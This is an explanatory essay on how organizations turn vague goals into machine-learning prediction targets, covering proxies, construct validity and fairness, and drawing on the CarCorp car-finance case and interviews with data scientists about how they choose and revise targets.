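# Problem formulation in algorithmic systems: how goals become prediction targets, and whether the targets are valid

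## What is problem formulation, and why does the choice of target matter?

Problem formulation is the work of turning a goal into a task that data and an algorithm can address. Organizations usually start with a looser goal, such as hiring good people, keeping customers, or finding the patients who need more care. Before a prediction algorithm can help, someone has to choose a quantity that exists in records and decide that predicting it will count as pursuing the goal. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, argued that the fairness of a data science project often depends as much on this choice as on any property of the finished model.

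### Targets, proxies and constructs

Most of the systems at issue rely on supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases with known outcomes. For example, a college may want to predict which of its admitted applicants will enrol. According to Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, the college first gathers its files on earlier applicants: school grades, test scores, home address, aid offered, and the share of the college's emails that each person read. These details are the features. Each file also records whether the applicant enrolled, which is the label. The quantity that the labels record, here enrolment, is the target variable, or target. A fitting procedure (often logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability) finds the weights that best match features to labels. The college then applies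 those weights to this year's applicants, whose decisions it doesn't yet know.

Analysts normally fit the model to one part of the old files, the training data, and measure its error rate on the rest, the test data. They use separate files for the test because a model could score perfectly on its training data just by memorizing them.

Enrolment is an unusually convenient target. A student either turns up or doesn't, and the registrar knows which. Many goals concern qualities that no register holds, such as health need or a teacher's effectiveness. Social scientists call an abstract quality of this kind, which nobody can observe directly, a construct. Anyone who wants to predict a construct has to settle for a proxy, a recorded quantity that takes its place. Construct validity is the degree to which the proxy captures the construct, and it has several aspects that researchers can examine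 separately. (Writers on discrimination also use "proxy" for a feature that gives away a person's race or sex, as a postcode can. That is a different problem, though the two often turn up together.)

### From a good employee to a sales figure

Passi and Barocas illustrate the swap with an employer who wants personable applicants for a sales team. The employer can't say what counts as personable or how to measure it, but does have sales figures, which are easy to monitor. So a "good" employee becomes one with high sales, and the hiring problem becomes predicting each applicant's sales and picking the applicants with the highest predictions.

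The sales figure leaves out personability, except where it leads to sales, and any work that adds to someone else's figures, such as training a newcomer or calming down a customer who buys from a colleague next month. It also reflects circumstances the employee did not create, such as being given a rich territory. The figure depends on the period it covers, too. Suppose one salesperson sells $900,000 in a year and quits, while another sells $600,000 a year and stays for four. A model that predicts first-year sales will rank the first above the second, although the second brings in $2.4 million over the four years.

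The employer could predict length of stay instead, and some employers do. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, whose tool estimated how likely employees were to leave. But length of stay doesn't measure how much an employee sells. Sales can still be a reasonable target. Barocas and Selbst argued that reasonable people will disagree about what "good" means, and that a model can only estimate what someone has already defined as good.

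### How the target affects fairness

These definitions can differ in whom they exclude, so choosing between them can raise legal questions. US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is formal or intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral falls harder on a protected group. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, describes disparate impact as unjustified and avoidable. Passi and Barocas give three reasons why the choice of target can determine whether a hiring model has a disparate impact, drawn from Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (*California Law Review*, 2016).

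The target may be correlated with a protected trait, in which case an employer who selects on it will select people from different groups at different rates. That alone is not illegal, since the employer may have a defensible reason to want the quality. But an employer could also pick a target because it tracks race or sex, and the intent would be hard to prove because the variable looks neutral. Or an employer with no bad intent could pick a target that serves the business no better than an alternative with a smaller disparity. Changing the target also changes which features matter. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of turnover, but dropped it, knowing that distance can track race in segregated cities. If the target had been sales, distance might not have emerged as a predictor.

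Organizations may also record the target less accurately for some groups. The usual example is arrests, which developers of policing tools use as a proxy for crime. Arrests give a racially biased picture of where crime occurs, and a model that learns from them reproduces the bias. Barocas and Selbst noted that if managers underrate disabled employees who perform as well as their colleagues, a model trained on the ratings will treat those ratings as accurate.

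Finally, a target may be harder to predict for one group than for another from the available features. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college. Reputation is a poor indicator of job skills, and members of some protected groups graduate from famous colleges at lower rates, so a model that relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable applicants in those groups. Richer data might fix this, but they cost money, and Barocas and Selbst left open whether the cost can justify assessing some people less accurately.

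Mismeasurement is the hardest of these problems to detect. An auditor can compare how often a model selects people from each group and how often it errs in each group, but the second comparison assumes that the labels are right. If the labels are wrong, the auditor may see a gap in selection rates and be unable to tell whether it comes from a real difference between the groups or from how the data were recorded.

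### Why a good test score can hide a wrong label

A hypothetical firm has test data on 200 past employees, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 50 people did good work. Managers labelled all 50 in group A as good, but only 30 of the 50 in group B. A model that reproduces the managers' labels exactly will score 100% on the test data, both overall and within each group, but it will misclassify the 20 good workers in group B whom the managers didn't label as good.

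Suppose a second model correctly identifies all 100 good workers. Its predictions differ from the managers' judgments of those 20 people, so its test accuracy is only 90%. A firm that chooses by test accuracy will reject this model even though it is the better one.

A held-out test set can reveal memorization but not errors in the managers' labels, because the same managers labelled both the training and test data. Collecting more records from them doesn't help either. Passi and Barocas conclude that there is "simply no way to know" when such a model is making mistakes, which seems right for anyone who has only this data. An independent record of performance could expose the error, but such records are hard to get. Barocas observes that correcting a tainted label requires knowing what an objective assessment would have been, and perhaps how the person would have performed without discrimination.

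### An old problem in statistics and data mining

Statisticians worried about this well before employers adopted machine learning. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, Hand (1994) complained that his colleagues used familiar techniques without first establishing what the client wanted to know. He considered translating the client's problem into a statistical question to be among the hardest parts of an analysis, and called right answers to wrong questions "errors of the third kind."

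In one of his examples, an English researcher and a French researcher compare two types of car, testing two of each. The English researcher measures miles per gallon. Cars of the first type get 1 and 4, an average of 2.5, while both cars of the second type get 2, so the English researcher prefers the first type. The French researcher measures gallons per mile. Cars of the first type use 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.625, while both cars of the second type use 0.5, so the French researcher prefers the second type because its average is lower.

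Neither researcher has made an arithmetic error. For a non-linear function *f*, such as the reciprocal, the average of *f*(*x*) generally differs from *f* of the average of *x*. Two measures can therefore give the same order for every pair of individual cars but different orders for the averages of groups. Hand resolved this by considering what the measure is for. Drivers usually want to cover a given distance, and for them gallons per mile is the better measure. If the researchers care about "efficiency" in a general sense, and both measures are only proxies that put cars in the right order, Hand thought they should not compare averages at all.

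Hand also objected that most teaching began after someone had already settled the question. He was still arguing this in 2026, in the book *What's the Question?* and an accompanying article for the magazine Significance. There he points out that analysts often judge classification tools by the share of cases they misclassify, which assumes that all kinds of mistakes are equally serious, and that this is seldom true for disease or fraud.

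The people who first applied machine learning to large business databases built a field around the same difficulty. Knowledge discovery in databases, or KDD, held its first workshops in 1989 and annual conferences from 1995. "Data mining" originally meant running the algorithms, while KDD covered the whole process, from reworking a question to preparing the data and using the results. According to Passi and Barocas, practitioners wrote the steps down as process models because they feared blind or mistaken applications.

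The most widely adopted of these is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which a consortium including DaimlerChrysler, SPSS and NCR drew up in the late 1990s. The manual, *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. The first phase includes converting a business goal into a data-mining problem. Chapman and colleagues warn, much as Hand did, that analysts who neglect the client's real objectives may spend great effort answering the wrong questions correctly.

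They say little about how to convert business goals into data-mining goals. Their instructions are to translate the business questions into data-mining goals and specify the type of problem, with a tip that redefining the problem may be wise. Their instructions for checking that hardware maintenance won't clash with the project are far more exact. Their main example also has a gap. The business goal is to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the data-mining goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given past purchases, demographic details and the price. But a customer with a high prediction may be one who would have bought the widgets anyway. Increasing sales requires knowing whom a catalogue or a discount would *persuade* to buy, which this prediction doesn't measure.

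Even people with technical training can struggle with problem formulation. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) gave 37 students, who had all taken at least one machine-learning course, a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm. Teams of students then had half an hour to define a prediction task in a field of their choice and trace a harm to its source. Several teams chose targets that were not well defined, such as creditworthiness or the fakeness of a news article. In the organ-transplant team, some members thought the task was to decide who *should* receive an organ, while others thought it was to predict who *would*. This was a short classroom exercise with no comparison group, so it can't show how common such confusion is among professionals. The researchers also surveyed the fairness literature and found that problem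 formulation had received little study compared with statistical modelling.

### Bad goal or bad technique? Financial aid in US colleges

When a formulation looks objectionable, critics tend to blame either the goal or the technique. Passi and Barocas test both explanations on financial-aid leveraging, the practice by which US colleges use aid to get the students they want at the lowest cost. They quote an example from the journalist Matthew Quirk, in which a college can spend $20,000 a year on full tuition for one needy student or split it into four $5,000 awards for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The wealthier students each pay the remaining $15,000, so the college receives $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years.

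GovTech, citing surveys by the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, reports that more than 60% of institutions use analytics in financial aid. Ten years earlier, 39% systematically collected and used such data. Colleges know exactly who enrolled, so the problem here is not an inaccurate label.

Jack Cook, who discussed a similar case in 2009, argued that the fault lay in the goal, and that the results would have been different if the college had looked for the most diverse class that would reach a certain graduation rate. Peter Danielson, writing the same year, put more weight on the technique. He argued that data mining increasingly structures how colleges recruit, and so leads them to ask questions they might not otherwise have asked. The evidence supports Danielson only partly at best. As Brookings notes, colleges managed enrolment in this way long before they had algorithms.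 Algorithms made the practice more precise. At one public university, software that searched for the best way to distribute scholarships raised the share of admitted out-of-state applicants who enrolled from 12.1% to 14.8%. Gains like this make the question more tempting to ask, even if colleges were already asking it.

Passi and Barocas accept that both explanations may be true, but find the combination "strangely unhelpful" because it leaves out the work between the goal and the model. In that work, a university defines student quality in a usable way, weighs it against cost and diversity, and decides how to use the predictions. Much of this consists of choosing small settings. Before running an optimizer, a college must choose one value to maximize and a list of constraints, such as a total budget or a rule that stronger applicants get larger merit awards. One vendor's default is to minimize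 scholarship aid while maintaining enrolment. A college could aim at graduation instead. Brookings worries mainly that few do, because an offer calculated to be just enough to enrol a student may leave that student without enough money to finish. The data needed to confirm this are not public.

Passi and Barocas call a problem formulation a negotiated translation, meaning that it depends on people's judgments, the available data and the methods at hand, and cannot be derived from the goal alone. One of them saw this happen while working for six months as a data scientist at a company where a car-finance project changed its target partway through.

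## How did a car-finance project turn the quality of a sales lead into a credit-score cutoff?

Passi and Barocas call the company DataVector. It is a large US e-commerce and media group that owns businesses in fields such as health and cars. A central team of eight to eleven people builds models for these businesses. Samir Passi worked on this team from June to November 2017 and led two of its projects, though not the car-finance one. Over those six months, Passi conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives, and wrote more than 400 pages of field notes. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) call the study the most detailed account so far of how problem formulation happens in practice, but they give its length as eighteen months rather than the six that Passi and Barocas report.

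Passi and Jackson's *Trust in Data Science* (2018) almost certainly describes the same project. The pseudonyms differ, but the dates and several quotations are identical. The paper also reports that DataVector knew the purpose was research and hired Passi after technical interviews. Employees could decline to take part. The company could decide which material Passi collected but had no say in the analysis. Passi agreed not to copy datasets or code, so nobody outside the company can rerun the models.

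### What makes a lead good?

CarCorp, one of DataVector's subsidiaries, collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a low credit score (roughly 300 to 600) or hardly any credit history. The industry calls lending to these people special financing, and each potential buyer is a lead. A lead's file contains a name, an address, mortgage and employment details, and sometimes the make of car the person wants. Car dealers pay CarCorp for leads because few dealers have the money or technical skill to find their own. CarCorp processed almost two million leads in 2017.

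Brian, a project manager at CarCorp, wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the company's leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some of his colleagues judged quality by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and from there they narrowed quality down to whether the person could get finance. But dealers approve loans in different ways, and one may turn down a person whom another would accept. The teams therefore defined a good lead for a dealer as a person whom that dealer can finance, and the task became matching each lead with the dealers most likely to finance that person.

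But CarCorp had few records of which applicants each dealer had approved or refused. Most dealers didn't report their decisions, and CarCorp had not found an effective incentive for them to do so. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting the decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data CarCorp already had.

Much of this early history comes from what Brian and Ron, a business analyst, remembered when Passi interviewed them in November 2017, after the project had ended. The events of June are better documented because Passi took notes on them at the time.

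### From dealers' decisions to credit scores

Ron illustrated the difficulty with an example of two applicants. They have the same age, income and housing payment, so they look alike in CarCorp's files, but their credit scores are very different, and a dealer can finance only one of them. If CarCorp happens to send that dealer mostly people the dealer can't finance, the dealer will stop buying leads.

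Credit scores would distinguish such people, and CarCorp's analysts had already found that adding the scores improved predictions of who would get finance. But CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, around 100,000 people, and only as ranges such as 476–525.

The reason was partly legal. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets a credit bureau release a report on someone in listed circumstances "and no other." One is that the consumer has given written instructions. Another is that the person asking intends to use the report in a credit transaction with the consumer, as a dealer arranging a loan does. CarCorp makes no lending decisions, and according to Passi and Barocas it could not get exact scores without each person's explicit consent. Applicants had no reason to give that consent, since CarCorp wasn't going to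 lend them anything. It therefore had to rely on score ranges, which came from a few affiliates that asked people to report their own scores and from leads it bought from lending agencies, which did have consent to check.

CarCorp's analysts had tried to predict the ranges from the rest of each file using traditional statistics, with little success. They wondered whether machine learning could do it. If so, CarCorp could fill in the missing 90% and treat people with high predicted scores as good leads. The credit score, which had been a feature, became the target.

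### Why 500?

The affiliates divided credit scores into different ranges. One might use 476–525 and 526–575, while another used 451–500 and 501–550, so a person with a score of 490 would fall into a different range depending on where the lead came from. Alex, the data scientist on the project, could not use overlapping ranges as classes and began trying to reconcile them.

The business analysts then came up with a shortcut. Market research, supported by word of mouth in the trade, indicated that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get special financing. If only that threshold mattered, most of the overlaps were harmless. For instance, the bands 376–425 and 401–450 overlap, but both are below 500, so Alex could combine them. The model now only had to predict whether each person's score was above 500.

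This worked for every band except those that crossed the threshold. A person in the 476–525 band could be on either side of 500, so the files contain no correct label for a model to learn. In June Alex complained that the band contained too many records. At best, the models did slightly better than a coin flip at separating the people in it. Passi and Barocas don't explain how Alex established the right answers for these people in order to score the models. Errors here also mattered most, because CarCorp particularly wanted to find applicants just above the threshold.

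Passi and Jackson report that Alex later reached an accuracy of 76% by deleting everyone in the 476–525 band from the data. They define accuracy as the share of people the model placed above 500 whose scores were in fact above 500. The figure is hard to interpret because neither paper gives the share of the remaining people who scored above 500. If that share was 76%, a model that placed everybody above 500 would be just as accurate.

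Alex could delete the borderline people only because CarCorp knew their bands. CarCorp had no band for nine in ten leads, so in actual use the model would have had to classify borderline people too, and its accuracy would probably have been lower than 76%.

### The search for more data, and the end of the project

Alex thought the files also had too few useful features. Marcus, a project manager on the data science team, looked for outside data, starting with free sources. He found figures from the US tax authority on incomes, tax returns and housing affordability by zip code, but none of them improved the model.

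On 16 June the team discussed buying data from Experian, one of the large credit bureaus. Alex couldn't say whether the data would help without trying them, which the team would have to pay to do. Cliff, the director of data science, suggested reading the description on Experian's website. The description didn't convince Alex, and the team bought nothing. Two months later the company halted the project.

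Alex blamed the data. Ron thought the business team had expected "magic" and that CarCorp's customers were unusually hard to model. People with good credit tend to resemble one another, in that they pay their bills and have a steady income. People with bad credit may have gambled, divorced, or lost a job some years ago, and most of this isn't in a lead's file. Ron believed a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp needed it to distinguish among people who nearly all had low scores.

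According to Passi and Barocas, the project stopped because the teams couldn't build an accurate model of this target or think of another target that the data would support. Passi and Jackson also describe a breakdown of trust. Alex had used a neural network, couldn't explain why it made particular predictions, and didn't think that this mattered much. The project manager remembered a short presentation with some numbers and the name of a technique. The business team didn't like the numbers and wouldn't agree even to a pilot, which Cliff had wanted so he could find out whether dealers thought the leads had improved. The pilot would have been the project's only test of what CarCorp had originally wanted to know.

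### What a chain of proxies hides

Passi and Barocas say CarCorp ended up with a chain of proxies. A credit score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, the decision stood in for the person's ability to get finance, and that ability stood in for the quality of the lead. Each substitution was reasonable enough, but Alex's accuracy figures measure only how well the model predicts the score.

An invented example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose the model picks 100 people, 76 of whom really have scores above 500, and dealers finance half of the applicants above 500 and a quarter of those below. Dealers will then finance 38 of the 76 and 6 of the other 24, or 44 people in all, so fewer than half of the leads from a model with 76% accuracy would get a loan. CarCorp would have needed good records of dealers' decisions to replace the invented rates with real ones, and it used credit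 scores in the first place because it lacked those records.

The word "negotiated" in Passi and Barocas's term "negotiated translation" fits because nobody chose the cutoff alone. Brian supplied the goal, the data scientists ruled out using dealers' decisions, and the business analysts proposed first credit scores and then the number 500. Dealers took no part in these discussions, but they influenced the choice by keeping their decisions to themselves. Smaller judgments also involved several people. Passi and Jackson report that at the end of May, Alex noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. Alex thought this was an error, since such people shouldn't need special financing, and proposed to fix it. Cliff and DataVector's chief technology officer objected that someone with a good salary may still have debts or a bankruptcy. If they had missed that meeting, Alex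 might have wrongly altered the records of tens of thousands of people.

Passi and Barocas contrast this with a faithful translation, in which analysts find the one technical problem that correctly expresses the business goal. Manuals such as CRISP-DM put most of that work in a project's first phase, although they let teams return to it later. At CarCorp, the target changed while Alex was already preparing the data. Guerdan and colleagues call this "swapping", which means replacing a candidate target that turns out to be infeasible with another.

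"Elastic" refers to the goal. The staff could say throughout that they were improving lead quality, but what they would have to do to improve it changed. Passi and Barocas believe that the staff's understanding of the goal changed too. Their evidence is that Ron explained the failure as a difficulty in separating people with credit scores around 500, which had not been anyone's aim at the start. This evidence is rather thin, because in an interview on the same day Ron also used the earlier definition of lead quality, the chance that a person could buy or finance a car from a particular dealer. He may have been explaining only why the last attempt failed.

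### Which version is fairer to someone with a score of 480?

Passi and Barocas compare how the two formulations would have affected borrowers. Suppose an invented applicant, Dana, has a credit score of 480, and CarCorp can send her details to three dealers. A matching model, trained on each dealer's past decisions, estimates her chances of getting a loan at 5%, 10% and 30%, so CarCorp sends her to the third dealer. It might still drop her if it required a minimum chance of, say, 40%. A model that classifies people by score would put her below 500 if it classified her correctly. CarCorp would then send her to none of the dealers, even though the third has financed people like her before. If the aim is to give people as many opportunities to borrow as possible, matching is fairer.

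Suppose that all three dealers have tended to refuse people from Dana's neighbourhood, whatever their credit scores. The matching model learns this from their decisions and puts her chances at 2% with each of them. The score-based model doesn't learn from dealers' decisions, so it is meant to treat Dana like anyone else with a score of 480. If her score rose to 520, CarCorp would offer her details even to dealers who had never lent to anyone in her neighbourhood. Someone who mainly wants to avoid repeating dealers' prejudices could therefore prefer the score-based model, even though it doesn't help Dana while her score is 480.

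Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which concern should take priority. They are right that the two principles conflict, but the argument for the cutoff has weaknesses they don't discuss. The cutoff of 500 came from what the trade knew about who gets approved, so it already reflects past lending. CarCorp also wouldn't know most people's scores and would predict them from files that include an address and employment details. If Dana's neighbours mostly had low scores, the model might well put her below 500 when her true score was 520. Dealers would also still decide whom to finance, so sending them unfamiliar applicants might not change how they lend.

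Passi and Barocas point out that the cutoff would also shape dealers' later lending, because CarCorp would stop sending people with scores below 500 to dealers who had financed such people before. New records would then contain fewer loans to people with low scores, which would make the cutoff look better justified than it was.

The analysis above covers only what the two versions would do. CarCorp never used either one, so there are no outcomes for real borrowers to compare.

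### Did anyone discuss the ethics?

Passi and Barocas report that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of their system. The consequences for someone like Dana followed from how the staff answered questions they treated as practical: which records existed, what Experian's data would cost, and how to deal with overlapping bands. Passi and Barocas judge that such considerations shaped the problem formulation much more than the practitioners' own values did.

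The sequence of events supports them, since every change of target at CarCorp has a documented practical cause and none has a documented moral one. Still, Passi could only record what people said in front of a colleague. Passi and Jackson mention that business staff hesitated to criticize the data science team when Passi interviewed them, and instead made remarks such as "your team did its best." They could have held back moral doubts too.

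Values can also shape a project without anyone raising them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects people's control over who sees their credit reports, and it was as much a reason as any that CarCorp had only rough credit-score ranges, and only for a tenth of its leads. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) follows a public-sector project in Brazil for 15 months as it developed a system for sorting citizens' policy proposals by theme. The researchers never applied their code for discrimination and bias to any of their six interviews, which resembles the silence at CarCorp, although their interview guide had no theme on ethics to prompt participants. But a political commitment to open technology and control over data did steer the project towards a small model built in-house. Of the 95 requirements the researchers reconstructed, 57 had never been written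 down in an issue or meeting note. A researcher who looks only for explicit debate could miss such values.

### Is problem formulation always negotiated?

Passi and Barocas claim that the specification of a data science problem is "always negotiated and elastic." They support this with one project at a company they can't name. The project never reached deployment, and one of the two researchers was on the team that worked on it. They chose it because the work of problem formulation was particularly visible there. They say they observed similar dynamics in several other projects. Passi and Jackson call their own cases "broadly representative" of a much larger number that they don't report, but readers can't check either statement.

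Whether prediction targets are always negotiated depends a good deal on what "negotiated" means. If it means only that somebody had to exercise judgment, the claim is safe, because someone always has to choose which data will represent the goal. Even a college with excellent enrolment records has decided to predict enrolment and not graduation. But we learn little about any particular project from a claim this broad. The more interesting claim is that different groups push for different targets and that the target changes when the data fall short. CarCorp shows that this can happen, but one case can't show that it always does.

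A case study can still support a general claim. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2013) argues that this depends on the case and how the researcher chose it. It gives the example of Galileo's claim about falling bodies. If the claim held for materials as different as metal and a feather, it could be expected to hold for most materials in between. Likewise, a researcher who wants to show that problem formulation is always negotiated should look for a project in which negotiation seems least likely. CarCorp is close to the opposite, because its vague goal and missing records made negotiation seem likely.

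Passi and Jackson's other case is a better test. Another DataVector subsidiary wanted to predict which customers would cancel a paid service. Cancellation is a clear event, and the target never changed, but people still negotiated over the form of the output and which mistakes mattered. Only about 30% of the customers that the better of two models flagged as likely to cancel did so. The data scientists responded by replacing yes-or-no labels with a ranked list of probabilities, which drew less attention to the wrong answers. The subsidiary's technology chief wanted a model that would catch everyone about to leave, even if it also flagged many who weren't, while the data scientists tried to avoid flagging customers who would stay.

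The limited evidence from other projects suggests the same thing. *Making data science systems work* (Passi and Sengers, 2020) describes staff negotiating what a system should do and how to judge whether it worked, but it is also based on six months with a corporate data science team and seems to draw on the same fieldwork. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) provides an independent case from a large international organization that was building a hiring system. The developers set out to do without the experts' knowledge, but over the two years of observation they ended up moving back and forth between excluding it and including it. Unlike CarCorp's model, this system went into use, but hiring managers rarely followed its suggestions, according to a summary of the study in *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025).

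The Brazilian project is the closest parallel. Its staff had to decide which themes the proposals should fall under, and several people worked on a draft list of categories before someone on the business side rejected it. As at CarCorp, staff then used something already available, in this case a vocabulary from the federal administration. The director of the body that had requested the work didn't think the vocabulary was good, only the best available at that moment, and complained that it was the administration's language, not citizens'. Ferreira and colleagues' study also shares some of the weaknesses of Passi and Barocas's. Ferreira was an engineer on the team and conducted the interviews, and the researchers found no evidence that the classifier had gone into production.

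The car-finance case has nonetheless become a standard reference, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites it to show that selecting a target involves judgment and negotiation. The case supports that claim well, but it doesn't show how often targets change as they did at CarCorp. Sivaraman and colleagues found only four papers that follow the development of a prediction task in detail, and suggest that researchers have little incentive to publish formulations that didn't work. Projects in which everyone agreed on the target in the first meeting may also be missing from the literature, because an ethnographer would have little to write about.

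## How do other data scientists choose a target?

Guerdan and colleagues looked at a wider range of projects by interviewing fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, between September and December 2023. People in both fields often want to predict things that no record contains, such as how engaged a student is or how much care a patient needs.

Each interview lasted about an hour. For the first 30 to 40 minutes, participants described a past project, including how their team picked the target and how they knew it was the right one. They then worked on an invented problem. Those in healthcare imagined building a model to help an emergency department identify patients with high "medical acuity", roughly how urgently they need care. They could predict any of five outcomes: admission to hospital, death in hospital, a return visit within three days, a stay of 12 hours,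 or a move to intensive care within 12 hours. Those in education imagined a system to find students at academic risk and had four outcomes, including dropping out and poor final-year grades. Participants said which outcomes seemed better or worse choices, then reconsidered after seeing charts of how well models predicted each one.

Guerdan and colleagues don't report how many participants changed their minds after seeing the charts, so we can't tell from this exercise how far good predictive performance sways people's choice of target. Their evidence therefore consists mostly of what people remembered about their own projects, and nobody compared these accounts with the models or the project files. The researchers also recruited participants from their own professional networks, and many of the detailed examples come from very experienced people. The study is better evidence of what data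 scientists sometimes do than of how often they do it.

### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan and colleagues describe the choice of a target as bricolage, a French word for tinkering that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used for making things from whatever is available. A bricoleur starts with odds and ends, tries them in different arrangements, and accepts a result that works even if it isn't ideal, whereas an engineer draws up a plan and obtains materials to suit it. One participant in their study said, "ultimately, you can't create data that don't exist," and most of the participants' data came from records that someone had kept for another purpose.

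Participants judged a possible target by five criteria. Validity is how well the target captures the concept the data scientist has in mind. Predictive performance is how closely a model's predictions match the recorded outcomes. The other three, which are more practical, are simplicity (how easy the target and model are to explain and maintain), resource requirements, and portability (how easily the same task can be moved to another place or institution).

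Improving a target on one criterion often made it worse on another. A participant who had directed data science at a large education company considered an essay-scoring model with several targets, which seemed likely to improve validity. The team dropped it because the extra code was unreliable and schools across the country used the tool. Another participant, who worked on an online maths tutoring platform, could have measured learning better by testing students more often, but didn't want to take up more of the school day. A data scientist working with veterinary records settled for coarse health information so the model could run in different clinics.

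### Five ways to change a target

When a target fell short, participants changed it in one of five ways, which Guerdan and colleagues call piggybacking, composing, swapping, bridging and refining.

Piggybacking means adopting a formulation that someone else has used. One participant, working on university admissions, proposed predicting whether an applicant's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had done so. The essay-scoring team also piggybacked, borrowing the best-known performance measure in their field, quadratic weighted kappa, which compares a model's scores with human scores and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A model optimized for this measure almost never gave the top score of six, probably because of the squared penalty. If an essay seems equally likely to deserve a 4, a 5 or a 6, a score of 5 can be wrong by at most one point, while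 a 6 could be wrong by two points and incur four times the penalty. Some students attempted an essay 30 to 60 times to get a perfect score, so the team switched to a measure that gave them some chance of getting one.

Composing combines several outcomes into one target. A participant who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students used a regression to predict grades from standardized test scores, and treated the difference between actual and predicted grades as work ethic. If students with a certain test score have an average grade of 3.2, a student with the same score and a grade of 2.7 is 0.5 below the prediction, which counts as a sign of poor work ethic. The participant later taught a first-year class and found that students with poor predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The predictions also agreed closely with who stayed in college and graduated.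 These results are encouraging, but the difference also includes everything else that lowers grades relative to test scores, such as an evening job or a strict school. An evening job could also make a student more likely to drop out, so the agreement with graduation records doesn't show that the model measures work ethic.

Swapping replaces one outcome with another, as at CarCorp. A healthcare researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome. It proved hard to predict, so the researcher swapped it for a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the blood and urine markers available as features. That close relationship also made the new target controversial, because the features may have come close to containing the outcome itself. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but said they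 would worry more about it in a clinic.

Bridging, which only two participants used, relies on an outcome that is easy to collect for everyone and checks it against a better one that is available for only a few. The tutoring platform wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons had helped poor readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. A colleague's work suggested that performance on an early lesson was a good proxy for reading ability. The team built a model that estimated reading ability from students' activity in that lesson, confirmed that it did reasonably well where test scores existed, and then used it for everyone else. Bridging therefore compares the target with a better measure, which CarCorp never did for its cutoff. The comparison is reassuring only if the schools that shared their scores resemble those that didn't.

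Refining means making smaller changes to the definition of a target. Human medicine has standard disease codes, but the veterinary data scientist had no equally mature system for deciding which dogs in the records had diabetes. They wrote a set of rules, asked a vet to look through clinical notes for animals the rules had misclassified, and added or changed rules to fix the mistakes. This took 20 to 30 rounds. They stopped when the definition covered the main aspects of the disease, and were willing to accept errors in about 10% of cases.

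### How did they judge validity?

Few participants used the vocabulary of measurement theory, but many asked the questions it recommends. Some reasoned about the concept without looking at particular records. In the emergency-department exercise, one participant objected to length of stay as a measure of acuity because a patient may wait 12 hours when the department is crowded or short of staff. Another wanted to know when students were "gaming" a lesson by using hints to get through questions without thinking. A student who tries hard may still get a question wrong, so the participant looked at response time as well as accuracy and hints, because students who were making an effort took longer.

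Others examined the data. One participant compared the share of patients with a given diagnostic code with the known prevalence of the disease, and took a large mismatch as a warning not to reuse the existing definition. The essay-scoring team printed out students' essays and asked former teachers on staff why a particular essay had received its score. Another participant ran a field study of a model that highlighted clinically relevant parts of medical records, and treated the time it saved clinicians as evidence that the highlighted parts were relevant. That inference is weaker than the others, because a model can also save time by leading clinicians to skip something important.

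These checks vary a lot in strength. A plausible prevalence can hide large errors. If 100 of 1,000 animals have a disease and a definition identifies 100 animals, the total is right even if only 50 of the identified animals are ill. Looking for individual mistakes, as the vet did, would catch this, but it takes an expert's time.

### Firm cutoffs for performance, flexible standards for validity

Guerdan and colleagues found that participants often tolerated weaknesses in validity if this made a project simpler or cheaper. Several had firm cutoffs for predictive performance, including one who used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project.

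AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positive cases a model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a case changes. The area equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen student who dropped out a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who didn't, counting ties as half. With 10 dropouts and 40 other students, there are 400 pairs of one dropout and one other student, and an AUROC of 0.7 means the model ranks 280 of them correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

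Stopping at 0.7 is a convention with no mathematical basis. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) note that researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent" when it reaches 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. They warn that such thresholds may encourage people to reanalyse their data until they pass. A data scientist who is free to change the target can also pass by choosing something easier to predict.

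Guerdan and colleagues suggest that performance standards are firmer than validity standards because a single number can express them, while judging validity requires several kinds of evidence. As a result, a valid target with an AUROC of 0.68 may fail while a less valid one with an AUROC of 0.8 passes. The researchers call the lowering of a standard over successive rounds of changes "standard erosion", and saw signs of it in several projects, where participants accepted weaker validity in return for better performance or simplicity.

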